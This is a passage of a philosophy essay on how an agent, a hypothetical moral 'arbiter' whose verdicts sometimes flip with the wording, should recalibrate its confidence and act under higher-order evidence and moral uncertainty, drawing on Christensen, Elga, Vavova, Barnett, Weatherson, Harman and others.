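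Separating the standards explains why both complaints about the arbiter seem fair. But the arbiter can have only one credence in verdict 17, so it also needs to know which standard should prevail. Nick Leonard raises this problem for Christensen's dilemmas, asking what makes lowering one's confidence the best response if the requirements to respect logic and to heed evidence of unreliability are both genuine. Christensen answers that there is also no formula for choosing between a simple theory and one that fits the data better, and nobody concludes that this choice is arbitrary. That is a fair reply, but it means that the figure of 0.86 has to come from a calibration rule, since the claim that the arbiter faces a dilemma doesn't supply it.

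Leonard instead proposes that nothing settles which requirement prevails. In *Normative indeterminacy in the epistemic domain*, Leonard and Cariani develop this view with the example of Sammy, who has seen strong evidence that almost everyone in her social group has an implicit bias that makes people like Carl seem far ruder than they are. She is an exception but doesn't know it. After meeting Carl several times, she judges that he is rude. She could keep her belief while thinking that her evidence doesn't support it, keep it and reject the doubt about her evidence, or accept the doubt and give up the belief. Leonard and Cariani hold that she must do one of these, but that it is indeterminate which. Their model builds on Knoks's *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, which treats such requirements as defaults that can give way, so Sammy need not violate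 a binding one.

Christensen objects that standing firm seems more irrational the stronger the evidence of unreliability is, which is hard to explain if the matter is indeterminate. An arbiter should move further from 0.99 if half its verdicts depend on wording than if one in 10,000 does. Leonard and Cariani allow that some rules may have more weight than others, which could help them accept this. But if the weights favor lowering confidence in a case like the arbiter's, what the arbiter should do is no longer indeterminate, and their advice about verdict 17 is the same as Christensen's.

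## Whether an agent can doubt its moral judgment without relying on it

Aisha can easily follow Independence. She sets aside her fuel calculation and asks how often pilots at her altitude get such calculations right, which she can answer without knowing how much fuel she has. Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, gives a similar example. Someone who has taken a drug that impairs mathematical reasoning should set aside their mathematical beliefs but can still use their knowledge of psychology and pharmacology to work out how the drug has affected them.

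The arbiter seems worse off. The news about framing gives it reason to doubt all 100 of its verdicts and any principles it has drawn from them. If it sets all of these aside, it may have nothing left to use in judging how reliable its moral judgment is. Independence might then require it to give up all its moral beliefs, or might have no implications for what it should believe.

The figure of 0.86 doesn't avoid this problem, because it depends on 95% of the stable verdicts being right. If the arbiter isn't allowed to trust its moral judgment at all, it has no obvious grounds for assuming 95% rather than 50%, and at 50% its expected accuracy would be no better than chance.

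### Keeping the doubt local

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) describes Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. Under Elga's equal weight view, Ann should set aside her own reasoning about abortion and ask how likely Beth is to be right. But the two have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. Since Ann has to set aside only her reasoning about abortion, she can use her other opinions to conclude that Beth is probably the worse judge of that issue.

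*Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (Vavova 2014) quotes a passage in which Elga argues that there is a limit to how much anyone can set aside. Suppose you know Jennifer Lopez both personally and from the tabloids. You can say what you would think of her if you ignored the tabloids. But there is no answer to what you would think of her if you ignored the fact that the Earth exists, because too much of your thinking depends on it. Similarly, there may be no answer to how reliable Ann would think she was about morality if she ignored all her moral beliefs. She can get definite guidance from moral doubt only if the doubt stays local and leaves her enough other moral opinions to reason with.

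In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga gives a further reason for limiting doubt. People can always discount how things look, as drivers do when a label on the mirror warns them that objects are closer than they appear. But once they have taken every such warning into account, they have to rely on some conclusion. Elga imagines a woman named Jill whose parents tossed a coin when she was an infant and, because of how it landed, gave her an injection that makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive. If she sees a video of the toss and the injection, she should accept that her considered opinion about God depends on the coin. If nobody could reasonably hold an opinion while believing that it depended on a coin toss in this way, no reasonable person could ever learn that such a thing had happened to them, which is absurd.

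Elga's treatment of Ann makes moral disagreement less troubling than it should be. People who agree with Ann about the related questions will usually agree with her about abortion too, so she will rarely meet an opponent she has to take seriously. Hilary Kornblith objected that Ann and Beth have enough in common that each should worry about the other's opinion, and Vavova agrees with him. In any case, the arbiter can't dismiss its opponent as Ann does, because its opponent is the same arbiter given a different wording.

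An agent can doubt part of its moral judgment while relying on the rest. For example, it can go on believing that deception counts against an act while asking how often it correctly weighs deception against a patient's distress. It can also test one of its 100 verdicts against the other 99. Each of those is as suspect as the one being tested, but together they are useful evidence if most of them are right.

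### Two readings of Independence

The arbiter's predicament also depends on what Independence requires of someone who has little left to go on after setting aside the disputed reasoning. Vavova takes up Christensen's distinction between two versions of the principle for disagreements. On the demanding version, you must move towards the other person's opinion unless you have good independent reason to think you are more likely to be right. On the permissive version, you must move only if you have good independent reason to think the other person is as likely to be right as you are.

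The two readings agree about simple cases. Suppose two friends with equally good records split a restaurant bill and get $43 and $49. Each has good reason to take the other's answer seriously and, based on their records, no reason to favor their own, so both should become less confident.

The readings have different implications for a disagreement with Zelda, an imaginary person who rejects everything you believe, moral or not. She disputes anything you could cite to show that you reason better than she does, so you have no independent reason to trust yourself. The demanding reading would require you to revise nearly all your beliefs. Christensen rejects it because it in effect requires people to answer the sceptic without assuming anything the sceptic denies. The permissive reading doesn't require you to revise anything, because you have no independent reason to think that Zelda is as likely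 to be right as you are.

Elga finds the same mistake in a sceptical argument that doesn't involve Zelda. Some states of mind are coherent and stable but mistaken, and nobody has an independent reason to think they aren't in one. If it followed that nobody has a good reason to think they aren't, nobody could reasonably be confident of anything. Elga doesn't explain how to block this inference, but he points out that anyone who accepts it has a far larger problem than the influence of a coin toss.

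On the demanding reading, the arbiter can be confident in verdict 17 only to the extent that something other than moral judgment supports it. Nothing does, so the arbiter would have to suspend judgment about the nurse, even if framing had never affected its verdicts. On the permissive reading, it can start from the trust it already had in its moral judgment and revise only in response to evidence of error. The flip rate is such evidence, and it indicates how large the revision should be. An arbiter that believed 95% of its stable verdicts were right should now be 0.86 confident, and one that believed 99% were right should be about 0.89 confident.

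Calibrationists therefore seem to need the permissive reading to set a level of confidence in a moral verdict. But on that reading, an arbiter that trusted itself too much before it received evidence of its unreliability will still trust itself too much afterwards.

Schoenfield (2022) doubts that self-doubt can be limited in a principled way. She points out that when people recognise they would have no grounds for a belief if they set it aside, they sometimes give it up and sometimes keep it. She argues that no reasoning aimed at truth or accuracy can settle which to do on a given occasion. If she is right, nobody can justify giving up beliefs in response to higher-order evidence without becoming a sceptic about everything.

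The arbiter's scores illustrate the difficulty. Lowering its credences from 0.99 to 0.86 improved its total from 13.73 to 12.04, but that calculation assumed that 14 of its verdicts were wrong. If the arbiter takes its credences of 0.99 at face value, it expects a total of 0.99 if it keeps them and a worse total of 2.68 if it lowers them to 0.86. So accuracy gives the arbiter a reason to calibrate only if it has already stepped back from its verdicts. The permissive reading at least distinguishes a measured fault from a merely possible one, which is a plausible reason to step back only when the fault has been measured. But it wouldn't persuade an arbiter that refused to step back at all.

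### Moral monsters and hard questions

Vavova uses the permissive reading to answer an argument for moral scepticism:

1. The correct response to disagreement with an equally good judge is to suspend judgment.
2. Equally good judges disagree about a lot of moral questions.
3. So we should suspend judgment about a lot of moral questions.

She accepts the first step for the sake of argument and disputes the second. Some apparent moral disagreements are really about facts, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. In others, one person is a better judge than the other. Suppose you disagree about abortion with both a friend who shares all your other moral views and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath who shares none of them. Your friend's opinion should worry you more, because your agreement on other moral questions gives you grounds for thinking your friend a good judge. The deeper a moral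 disagreement goes, the less basis you have for judging that the other person is as reliable as you are.

This is how Vavova deals with moral monsters such as Setiya's stranger. She asks what reason we have to take their opinions seriously, rather than what entitles us to dismiss them, and she thinks we have no such reason. Setiya anticipated this reply. He argued that if there is no fact about how reliable the stranger is once we set our moral beliefs aside, then there is no fact about how confident we should be either, which is no better than scepticism.

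Vavova answers that her principle covers only one kind of evidence. She compares it with David Lewis's Principal Principle, which roughly requires people to match their credences to the objective chances they know about. That principle doesn't apply to someone who doesn't know the chance of rain, but they may still have good reason to expect rain. Likewise, whether we may stay confident when faced with a moral monster depends on the rest of the theory of rationality, which she admits is unfinished. Her reply therefore defeats one argument against our basic moral beliefs without showing that they are justified.

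Some disagreements remain, such as those between friends about euthanasia and between philosophers about moral theories. Vavova accepts that people may have to suspend judgment in these cases, and she thinks this is the right result. On hard moral questions the evidence is unclear and personal stakes tend to bias people, so a humble person would be close to suspending judgment even before hearing that anyone disagreed. She also thinks that an even split among 100 equally good judges favors suspending judgment, while a split of 70 to 30 allows the majority more confidence.

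Whether a nurse may lie to a patient is a harder question than whether people may kick puppies, which Vavova uses as an easy case, and probably an easier one than whether the death penalty is ever just. If the question is hard enough, the arbiter's credence of 0.99 was too high even before it learned about framing. But an arbiter that had already allowed for the mistakes agents make on close questions should correct less when it learns that wording causes some of them.

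### What two contrary verdicts prove

Vavova also raises a more basic problem for arguments that evolution made our moral beliefs unreliable. It seems that to find out that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken, we would have to compare them with the moral truth, and we can't do that if we have set aside all our moral beliefs.

Koon replies with counterexamples. Luke, a child with a disease that makes him insensitive to moral considerations, hears the word "morality" on television and asks his mother whether he is a reliable judge of it. She says he isn't, which gives him strong evidence that his moral judgments are unreliable, though he barely knows what morality is. His mother presumably knows more, but Koon thinks nobody needs moral knowledge in some other cases. For example, if we discovered that aliens had chosen our moral instincts by a random process, we should doubt our moral judgment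 and have no view about what morality requires.

Changing how the cases are framed is a more direct way to detect error. Koon mentions in a note that logically inconsistent judgments can reveal unreliability by their form alone. Suppose researchers give the arbiter all 100 cases in each of two wordings, and in 20 cases it condemns the act under one wording and excuses it under the other. One verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong, so the researchers can conclude, without relying on any moral opinions, that at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong.

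If the arbiter was equally likely to have received either wording, its expected accuracy can't be above 0.90, and it can know this even if it sets aside all its verdicts. But it can't learn from counting how many of the other 160 verdicts are right, so it still needs some trust in its moral judgment to reach the specific estimate of 0.86.

The argument also assumes that the two versions of a case are morally equivalent. Klenk remarks in *Change in Moral View* that learning it was a Tuesday when you formed your view about eating meat gives you no reason to change that view, because weekdays have nothing to do with whether eating meat is permissible. For the same reason, it would be alarming to learn that you would have formed the opposite view on a Wednesday. Both reactions depend on the judgment that weekdays are morally irrelevant, which is a moral judgment, though a very modest one.

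How much moral judgment the arbiter needs depends on the kind of frame. If only the order of the cases changes, it has to assume that what someone read beforehand doesn't affect whether the nurse acted wrongly. Hardly anyone would deny that. If the wording changes, it also has to assume that both descriptions convey the same facts. A nurse who "told the patient something untrue" might have made an honest mistake, but the word "lied" rules that out. Unless the rest of the description rules it out too, the arbiter could consistently excuse the first nurse and condemn the second. Whether the descriptions convey the same facts is mainly a question about what the words mean, and the arbiter can settle it without deciding when lying is wrong.

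The assumption is much more substantial when researchers replace "Jim" with "you", and Demaree-Cotton disputes it in that case. Moral theories disagree about whether people's special knowledge of themselves affects what they may do. An arbiter that had set aside all its moral views couldn't tell whether changing its verdict here was an error or a proper response to a different case. Excluding such changes from its flip rate would be safer.

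So the arbiter can doubt these verdicts without relying on them, but it has to keep believing that the differences between the frames are irrelevant. If it set that belief aside too, it would lose its evidence of error, and so its reason for setting the belief aside.

### Why the defeat is only partial

One might still argue that an agent whose verdicts depend on wording shouldn't trust them at all. Thurow describes an argument of this kind by Norbert Paulo in a review of the book *Higher-Order Evidence and Moral Epistemology*. Paulo calls a process minimally reliable if irrelevant factors mostly don't affect it and we can explain the cases where they do. He argues that moral intuitions fail this test because many irrelevant factors affect them, some only slightly, and nobody has a systematic explanation of why. He concludes that we shouldn't trust them.

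The arbiter meets the first condition, since four-fifths of its verdicts are stable, but it can't explain why the others aren't. That seems a poor reason to ignore all its verdicts. A thermometer that gave a wrong reading one time in seven would still be worth consulting, even if nobody knew why it failed.

Barnett, in *Higher-Order Defeat in Realist Moral Epistemology*, gives a more detailed account of when evidence of unreliability removes a belief's justification altogether. Leaving aside some special cases, he thinks that such evidence fully defeats the belief only if it meets these conditions:

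1. The person has the evidence, and nothing else they know defeats it.
2. It is hostile, either because it challenges the first-order evidence directly or because it suggests that there is contrary evidence somewhere else.
3. If the challenge is direct, it "latches" onto the evidence the person is relying on. Someone who hears that a certain argument is bad, without realising that it is their own argument, has no reason to doubt their grounds.
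4. It is strong enough to remove the justification rather than only weaken it.

Barnett's most important claim is that being unable to tell how reliable your evidence is doesn't count as hostile. If you learn that a drug gives you an even chance of hallucinating, you should stop trusting what you see. But a small child can have justified beliefs about what it sees without any idea how reliable its eyesight is, and most adults couldn't prove that theirs is reliable. Barnett distinguishes having no idea of a probability from putting it at one half. He imagines a layperson who has the equations for an electron's spin but can't solve them. If asked for the probability that the spin is up, she should say she doesn't know, even if the correct answer is one half.

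Barnett applies this to moral disagreement. Each side has usually had some thoughts that haven't occurred to the other, so you have no way to assign probabilities to your opponent being better placed to judge than you, worse placed or equally well placed. He concludes that most moral disagreements should make people less confident but shouldn't make them give up their beliefs. He makes an exception for disputes that have been discussed so thoroughly that neither side has anything to add, but he thinks these are uncommon in ethics.

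The arbiter's news challenges its evidence directly, and the challenge applies because the arbiter knows that its own way of weighing moral reasons is in doubt. But a flip rate of one in five is too low for full defeat. On Barnett's account, the arbiter's ignorance of how many of its stable verdicts are right doesn't defeat them either, so he reaches much the same result as the permissive reading, for a different reason.

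His categories are better suited to deciding whether to keep a belief than to deciding how confident to be. He calls news friendly if it says that one's evidence is more likely than not to be right, so a report that the arbiter's verdicts are right 86% of the time would count as support for verdict 17. Yet an arbiter that was 0.99 confident in that verdict should become less confident when it hears this.

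Thurow wonders whether Barnett's solution is too good to be true, because it seems to allow someone to think, "This act is wrong, but I can't tell whether my evidence makes that at all likely." He compares this with a basketball player who thinks, "The shot is going in, but I can't tell whether shooting like this makes that at all likely." The player sounds irrational. The child with good eyesight doesn't, but has never considered the question. An arbiter that had considered it and had no answer would be more like the player. It can avoid this by estimating its reliability from the moral beliefs it still trusts, though the estimate will still depend on its moral judgment.

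### Saul's argument from bias

Saul (2018), in *Scepticism and Implicit Bias*, presents a challenge very like the arbiter's, based on evidence about real people. Implicit biases are largely unconscious tendencies to associate certain traits with members of particular social groups. Studies suggest, for example, that people judge otherwise identical CVs differently depending on the race they associate with the name. Saul argues that these biases have probably distorted a great many beliefs, because much of what anyone believes comes from other people's testimony and arguments. Like the arbiter, people generally can't tell which ones are distorted. She also thinks techniques for reducing bias can help only with future judgments, not existing beliefs.

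Director (2018), in *A Dilemma for Saulish Skepticism*, argues that Saul's argument either defeats itself or doesn't lead to scepticism. If it shows that we can't trust our faculties, then we can't trust her evidence either, because she used her own faculties to read the psychological studies and the psychologists used theirs to conduct them. If it shows only that we should be less confident in our faculties, for example by lowering our credence that they are reliable from 0.8 to 0.6, then the argument doesn't defeat itself. But we should still think that our faculties are probably reliable, and Director doesn't count that as scepticism.

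Saul's statements vary in strength, as Director acknowledges, and at one point she says only that we have good reason to think we are mistaken about a great deal. He defends his stronger interpretation partly by arguing that if we can't tell which of our beliefs are biased, we ought to regard all of them as biased. This doesn't follow, because the arbiter can't tell which 20 of its 100 verdicts are frame-determined, yet it should still expect 86 of the 100 to be right. If it treated them all as frame-determined, it would be only 0.5 confident in each.

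The arbiter avoids self-defeat more easily than Saul does. The researchers who measured its flip rate had to read, count and compare, and the news gives it no reason to doubt that they can do so. A credence of 0.86 also doesn't make it a sceptic by Director's standard, which is a credence of 0.5 or lower.

### When the principle itself is in doubt

Calibrationists also face a self-defeat objection. Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Both it and calibrationism have able opponents, so anyone who accepts either view seems bound by it to become less confident in it. This raises the same puzzle as before, because people who give up the view in response lose their reason for giving it up.

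Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, responds that people should give ground in disagreements about many matters, but not in disagreements about disagreement itself. Despite looking like special pleading, this exception draws on an argument by Lewis and Hartry Field that our most fundamental methods of forming beliefs must recommend themselves, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The exception removes the puzzle, and it also means that people should keep their confidence in the principle however strong the evidence that they are bad at judging such principles.

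Christensen's solution is to keep following the principle while doubting it, which needs no exception. He can defend this because the principle doesn't require people to adopt whichever beliefs they now think most rational. Although it involves akrasia, his solution seems better suited to a fallible agent, because evidence can count against the principle while the agent can still use it.

Koon argues that doubting the principle wouldn't justify keeping the original beliefs. In his example, Eric reaches conclusions about several difficult moral questions and then learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all reasoning about what people ought to do or believe. He decides to suspend judgment about the moral questions, and then realises that the drug may have distorted that decision too. It would be strange if this second discovery entitled him to return to his moral conclusions. Koon thinks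 Eric should suspend judgment about all of it, even though Eric can't be confident that he should.

The news about framing concerns only moral verdicts, so it gives the arbiter no such reason to doubt its views about rationality. If the arbiter later learned that its judgments about epistemic principles were also right only 86% of the time, it could follow Christensen and stay at 0.86 on verdict 17. If it instead hedged, giving a weight of 0.86 to calibrating and 0.14 to staying at 0.99, its credence that the nurse acted wrongly would rise only to about 0.88.

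## What an agent should do once it is less sure of its verdicts

Suppose the arbiter settles on a credence of 0.86 that the nurse acted wrongly, and now has to decide whether to report the nurse to a disciplinary board. A report is worth 1 if the verdict is right. It costs 9 if the verdict is wrong, because a false accusation could end a career. Staying silent counts as 0. If p is the arbiter's credence in its verdict, the expected value of reporting is

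p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9,

which is positive only when p is above 0.9. An agent immune to framing, with a credence of 0.95, would expect to gain 0.5 by reporting. The arbiter would expect to lose 0.4, so it should stay silent, even though it still thinks the nurse probably acted wrongly.

If a mistaken report does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold for reporting is 0.5. The drop in confidence from 0.95 to 0.86 then lowers the expected value of reporting from 0.90 to 0.72, but the arbiter should still report the nurse. The drop changes the right choice only if a mistaken report does between about 6 and 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If the harm is less than that, the arbiter should report at either level of confidence, and if it is more, at neither.

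The arbiter may also be able to check its verdict before reporting it. Suppose that rereading the case in a second wording would expose any frame-determined verdict. The verdict would hold four times out of five, and the arbiter could then report it with a credence of 0.95 and an expected gain of 0.5. Otherwise it would stay silent. Checking first is therefore worth 0.4 on average, compared with 0 for staying silent without checking. With equal stakes, the check would be worth nothing, because acting on a coin toss would be no worse than staying silent.

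### What counts as holding back

The example treats silence as the neutral option, but which option looks neutral can depend on how the question is worded. Suppose the arbiter sits on the board and requires a credence of 0.9 before it acts. If the board asks whether to discipline the nurse, the arbiter won't say yes, because it is only 0.86 sure that the nurse acted wrongly. If the board asks whether to clear the nurse, the arbiter won't say yes to that either, because its credence that the nurse did nothing wrong is only 0.14. What happens to the nurse then depends on which question the board asked.

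The remedy is to count the harms of both options, but an agent swayed by wording may overlook some of them. For example, a nurse who did act wrongly may lie to other patients if nobody intervenes. If the original figures left out this harm and it is rated at just 0.5, silence has an expected value of −0.43, slightly worse than the −0.40 for reporting. Wording may also have influenced the figure of 9. If another description of the nurse's career would have led the arbiter to rate the harm of a false report at 5, its threshold would have been 0.83, and it should have reported.

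Some moral choices have no obviously safe option. Weatherson (2014) points out in *Running Risks Morally* that a legislator who bans abortion or meat-eating takes a serious moral risk, because the ban may restrict people's liberty without sufficient reason. He is more willing to grant that an individual who orders tofu has chosen a safe option.

### Whether to hedge against moral doubt

All of this assumes that the arbiter should take its own moral uncertainty into account when it acts, a practice philosophers call moral hedging. In a well-known application, *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2012) argues that killing animals for food is "morally reckless" even for someone who thinks it is probably permissible. That person should still admit that it may be a wrong comparable to murder, and killing the animals risks that wrong for no comparable moral gain.

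In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) defends hedging from the premise that rational people act in line with their beliefs about what they ought to do. He uses an example from Ralph Wedgwood to explain why this doesn't mean always doing what they believe is best. Someone is 99.9% sure that an action will save one life and do nothing else of moral importance, but sees a 0.1% chance that it will kill a million people. They believe the action will turn out for the best, yet taking it would be irrational. What people should do therefore depends on how sure they are and how bad a mistake would be.

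That example involves uncertainty about consequences. To extend the point to morality, Tarsney compares two cases. In the first, from Frank Jackson, a doctor has three drugs. One of the first two is a complete cure and the other is a deadly poison, but she can't tell which is which. The third is a partial cure. She should prescribe the third, although she is certain it isn't the best.

In the second case, a dictator is evenly divided between two moral theories, one that values pleasure and one that values human excellence. One social plan scores 100 for pleasure and 0 for excellence, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 95 for both. Tarsney thinks that nearly anyone in this position would choose the third plan and consider the choice reasonable, even though it is certain not to be the best plan under either theory. If so, degrees of moral belief matter to rational choice just as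 degrees of factual belief do.

Even people who accept this don't have to hedge. On a view called My Favorite Option, an agent should do whatever is most likely to be permissible, regardless of how bad the alternatives might be. If silence would be wrong whenever the verdict is right, the arbiter should then report the nurse at any credence above 0.5, and the news about framing would not change that. The drop to 0.86 matters in the example because hedging also considers how serious the possible wrong is.

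Hedging requires a way to compare how much is at stake on different moral views. A later article, *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019), argues that philosophers have been too simplistic in drawing practical conclusions from moral uncertainty. People can reasonably make these comparisons in different ways, and uncertainty about one moral issue can affect what they should do about another. The arbiter's problem is simpler because it doubts how it weighed honesty against distress and doesn't need to compare whole moral theories. But it still needs figures like 1 and 9, which have to come from its own moral judgment.

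Weatherson rejects moral hedging altogether. In one of his cases, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener, but she recently kept arsenic in a similar one. She would act wrongly by using the unmarked bottle even if its contents turned out to be harmless. Martha, by contrast, is choosing between steak and tofu. She has studied the arguments and is almost sure, correctly, that eating meat is permissible. She does nothing wrong by eating the steak, because she is unsure only about whether the consequences matter morally, not about what they will be.

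His main reason is that a good person rescues a drowning child because the child needs help, not from a desire to do whatever turns out to be right. Martha doesn't think the cow's interests outweigh her dinner, so she could refuse the steak only out of concern for morality as such, which Weatherson, following Michael Smith, regards as a fetish. But he allows that people may reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly or a form of free-riding. The arbiter could likewise stay silent because a report might be unfair to a nurse who was trying to spare a patient distress. This would be concern for the nurse, which seems enough to justify caution in the example.

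Weatherson also argues that hedging needs a rule, and people can be unsure which rule is right. In one example, an agent divides her confidence among three moral theories. One option has a 0.6 chance of being permissible and an expected moral value of −8, while another has a 0.4 chance and an expected value of −1. Defenders of hedging disagree about which she should choose, and a further rule for settling their dispute would be just as contestable. So every theory must at some point hold people to a standard they may not accept, and Weatherson would rather that standard be what is really valuable.

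He is right that guidance has to stop somewhere. But the arbiter can apply a rule about error rates and stakes, whereas it can't tell which of its verdicts match what is really valuable. If it faced the same stakes after each of its 100 verdicts and acted on all of them, it would gain 86 and lose 126, for a total of −40, compared with 0 if it never acted.

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, objects to what hedging implies about blame:

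1. If people should act on their degrees of moral belief, someone who is certain of a false moral view should do what that view requires.
2. People are blameworthy only if they do something they shouldn't have done, given their state of mind.
3. So people who do terrible things while certain that morality requires them are not blameworthy for doing them.
4. But they are. Max, for example, kills innocent people for the Mafia out of a sincere belief in loyalty to the "family", and he is clearly to blame.

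Harman concludes that what people should do usually depends on their factual beliefs and on what is actually morally important. In another of her examples, an apparently cautious choice is wrong. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He hears speeches that leave him 10% confident that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If he thinks the possible wrong is grave enough, hedging requires him to break his promise. Harman thinks he would then be mistreating his daughter because of her sex, and that she could rightly resent it.

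Sepielli (2017) replies that hedging should use epistemic probabilities, meaning how probable the moral claims are given the evidence, not just how probable the agent thinks they are. Max's certainty then doesn't justify killing, and Bob's 10% doesn't count if the speeches gave him no good reason for it. This version also suits the arbiter, whose 0.86 comes from evidence about its reliability rather than a passing doubt.

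Harman finds it plausible that someone who gives some weight to a warning about their way of reasoning should be less sure of the conclusion it led them to, so her objection doesn't show that the arbiter should have stayed more confident. She could accept the arbiter's credence of 0.86 but deny that it affects whether the arbiter should report the nurse. On her view, that depends on what the nurse did and whether it deserves a report. This standard is plausible for judging the arbiter afterwards, but it gives the arbiter no way to use what it has learned about its own errors.

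### The pilot who flies on with passengers

Calibrationists think that Aisha, the pilot short of oxygen, should have a credence of 0.5 that she has enough fuel, so they can easily explain why it would be reckless for her to fly passengers to Hawaii based on her own calculation. This is harder to explain on the steadfast view or level-splitting, because both allow her to remain 0.99 sure that she has enough.

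The full plane confuses the test because the stakes are high enough that Aisha should turn back even at her original credence of 0.99. Suppose that reaching Hawaii is worth 1 more than turning back, and that running out of fuel is worth 1,000 less. Then she should turn back unless she is more than 99.9% sure she has enough fuel. A better test uses smaller stakes. Suppose a fuel shortage would only force a landing that damages the plane, which is worth 20 less than turning back. Relative to turning back, flying on then has an expected value of 0.79 at a credence of 0.99 and −9.5 at 0.5. It still seems reckless to fly on, but her original credence would not explain why, since it now favors flying on.

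Defenders of the steadfast view can point out that half of all pilots in Aisha's condition get such calculations wrong, so anyone who knows only that she is short of oxygen should refuse to fly with her. This explains why her passengers should object, but not what is wrong with her own decision if she is entitled to be 0.99 sure and has weighed their interests properly. A passenger who had checked the calculation with a clear head could reasonably tell her to fly on, but Aisha has no clear-headed check to rely on.

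A level-splitter might say that Aisha should keep her credence at 0.99 but act on 0.5, the credence she thinks her evidence supports. This gives the right advice, but her credence of 0.99 then doesn't affect her decision. Lasonen-Aarnio can say instead that flying on shows a bad habit of ignoring warnings. This seems true, but the habit is bad because it means relying on a calculation that is probably unsound, and Aisha relies on the same calculation when she remains 0.99 sure about the fuel.

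Harman's account of recklessness doesn't help them either. She describes Barbara, a police officer who has promised to practise at a shooting range and thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. Barbara shouldn't shoot, simply because she might kill someone. The parallel explanation for Aisha is that she might run out of fuel. But given her own confidence, that risk is large enough only if she is less than 0.99 sure that she has enough.

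The charge of recklessness is therefore good evidence that Aisha's confidence should fall. It is weaker evidence about the arbiter, because Weatherson accepts the charge against Carla and rejects it against Martha. He could say that an arbiter that knows all the facts about the nurse is like Martha. But the arbiter also has a measured rate at which its verdicts change for no good reason, which is relevant factual evidence that Martha lacks. Reporting the nurse without even reading a reworded version of the case looks careless, though someone who rejects moral hedging may disagree.

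### Asking other people

If the arbiter can't check its verdict alone, it could ask someone else. Weatherson discusses an example from Dan Moller in which Frank, the dean of a medical school, consults an ethics committee about two research plans. All ten members think plan B is permissible, but four think plan A is a moral catastrophe. Plan A would save Frank a little paperwork, but Moller thinks choosing it would be badly wrong. Weatherson replies that the four may know facts that Frank doesn't, in which case Frank should listen to them. If they are only applying a different moral theory to facts everyone knows, Weatherson thinks Frank may ignore them.

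This overlooks that their opinion can also be evidence that Frank has reasoned badly. In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore the view that other people's moral testimony can never make it reasonable to form a moral judgment, but can sometimes make it reasonable to revise one, by becoming more or less confident or by suspending judgment. They consider only testimony that gives a verdict without reasons or new facts.

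Many philosophers think there is something wrong with adopting a moral view just because someone else holds it. Someone who believes only on her partner's word that euthanasia is permissible doesn't understand why it is permissible, and may lack the feelings that normally go with a moral judgment. Lee and colleagues point out that these objections concern new judgments. They don't apply to someone who merely becomes less sure of a judgment she already holds.

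A third complaint is that relying on others gives up one's autonomy. This complaint is harder to limit to new judgments, because letting other people change one's confidence also seems to give them some control. Lee and colleagues answer that the testimony is first evidence about how well one's own judgment is working, and that paying attention to such evidence is a mark of an autonomous thinker.

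The restriction matters when several advisers disagree with the arbiter. One equally reliable and independent adviser lowers the arbiter's credence that the nurse did wrong to 0.5, and a second lowers it to 0.14, which makes the opposite verdict more likely. On the view that Lee and colleagues explore, the arbiter may suspend judgment but may not conclude, on the advisers' word alone, that the nurse did nothing wrong. The restriction doesn't affect whether to report the nurse, since reporting is a bad bet at both 0.5 and 0.14. It could matter if the arbiter had to decide whether to vouch for the nurse.

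Lee and colleagues also note that extra advisers add little unless they are independent of one another. Advisers who share the arbiter's susceptibility to framing may not be independent of the arbiter either. Suppose there are two wordings, the same cases are frame-determined for everyone, and other mistakes are independent. The table shows the arbiter's credence after one adviser gives a verdict, and the expected value of reporting the nurse if the adviser agrees.

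| Adviser | Credence if the adviser agrees | Credence if the adviser disagrees | Value of reporting after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes independently | 0.97 | 0.50 | +0.74 |
| Shares the bias and read the same wording | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Shares the bias and read the other wording | 0.997 | 0.50 | +0.97 |

Agreement from an adviser who read the same wording is weak evidence, because wording that misled the arbiter would have misled the adviser too. Adding more such advisers can't solve the problem. Even if their agreement ruled out every other kind of mistake, 10 of the remaining 96 verdicts would still be wrong, which leaves the arbiter's credence just below 0.9. But an adviser with the same weakness who read the other wording is more useful than an independent one, because agreement then shows that the verdict stays the same when the wording changes. The arbiter should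 therefore check which wording its advisers read before counting how many agree.

According to Kappel and Andersen (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, someone's disagreement with you on a moral question is evidence that you made a mistake in your reasoning, and you should become less confident unless something defeats that evidence. They offer this as an improvement on the standard view, on which equally good judges who disagree should suspend judgment or move towards the average of their credences.

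The two approaches can give different results for the arbiter. Suppose an adviser who has never heard of framing is 0.99 sure that the nurse did nothing wrong. Averaging would lower the arbiter's credence in its verdict to about 0.44. But agents of the arbiter's kind are just as sure of their frame-determined verdicts as of their other verdicts, so the adviser's extra certainty is not further evidence that the arbiter made a mistake. If the arbiter treats the disagreement only as evidence of error, as Kappel and Andersen suggest, it has no reason to lower its credence below 0.5.

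On their account, the arbiter also has reason to ask what kind of mistake the disagreement indicates. Under the assumptions in the table, framing causes nearly three-quarters of the disagreements between advisers who read different wordings and none of those between advisers who read the same wording. The arbiter can't dismiss the first kind by blaming the wording the adviser read, because the wording it read itself is just as likely to be at fault. Agreement among advisers who read the same description is not evidence that framing had no effect.

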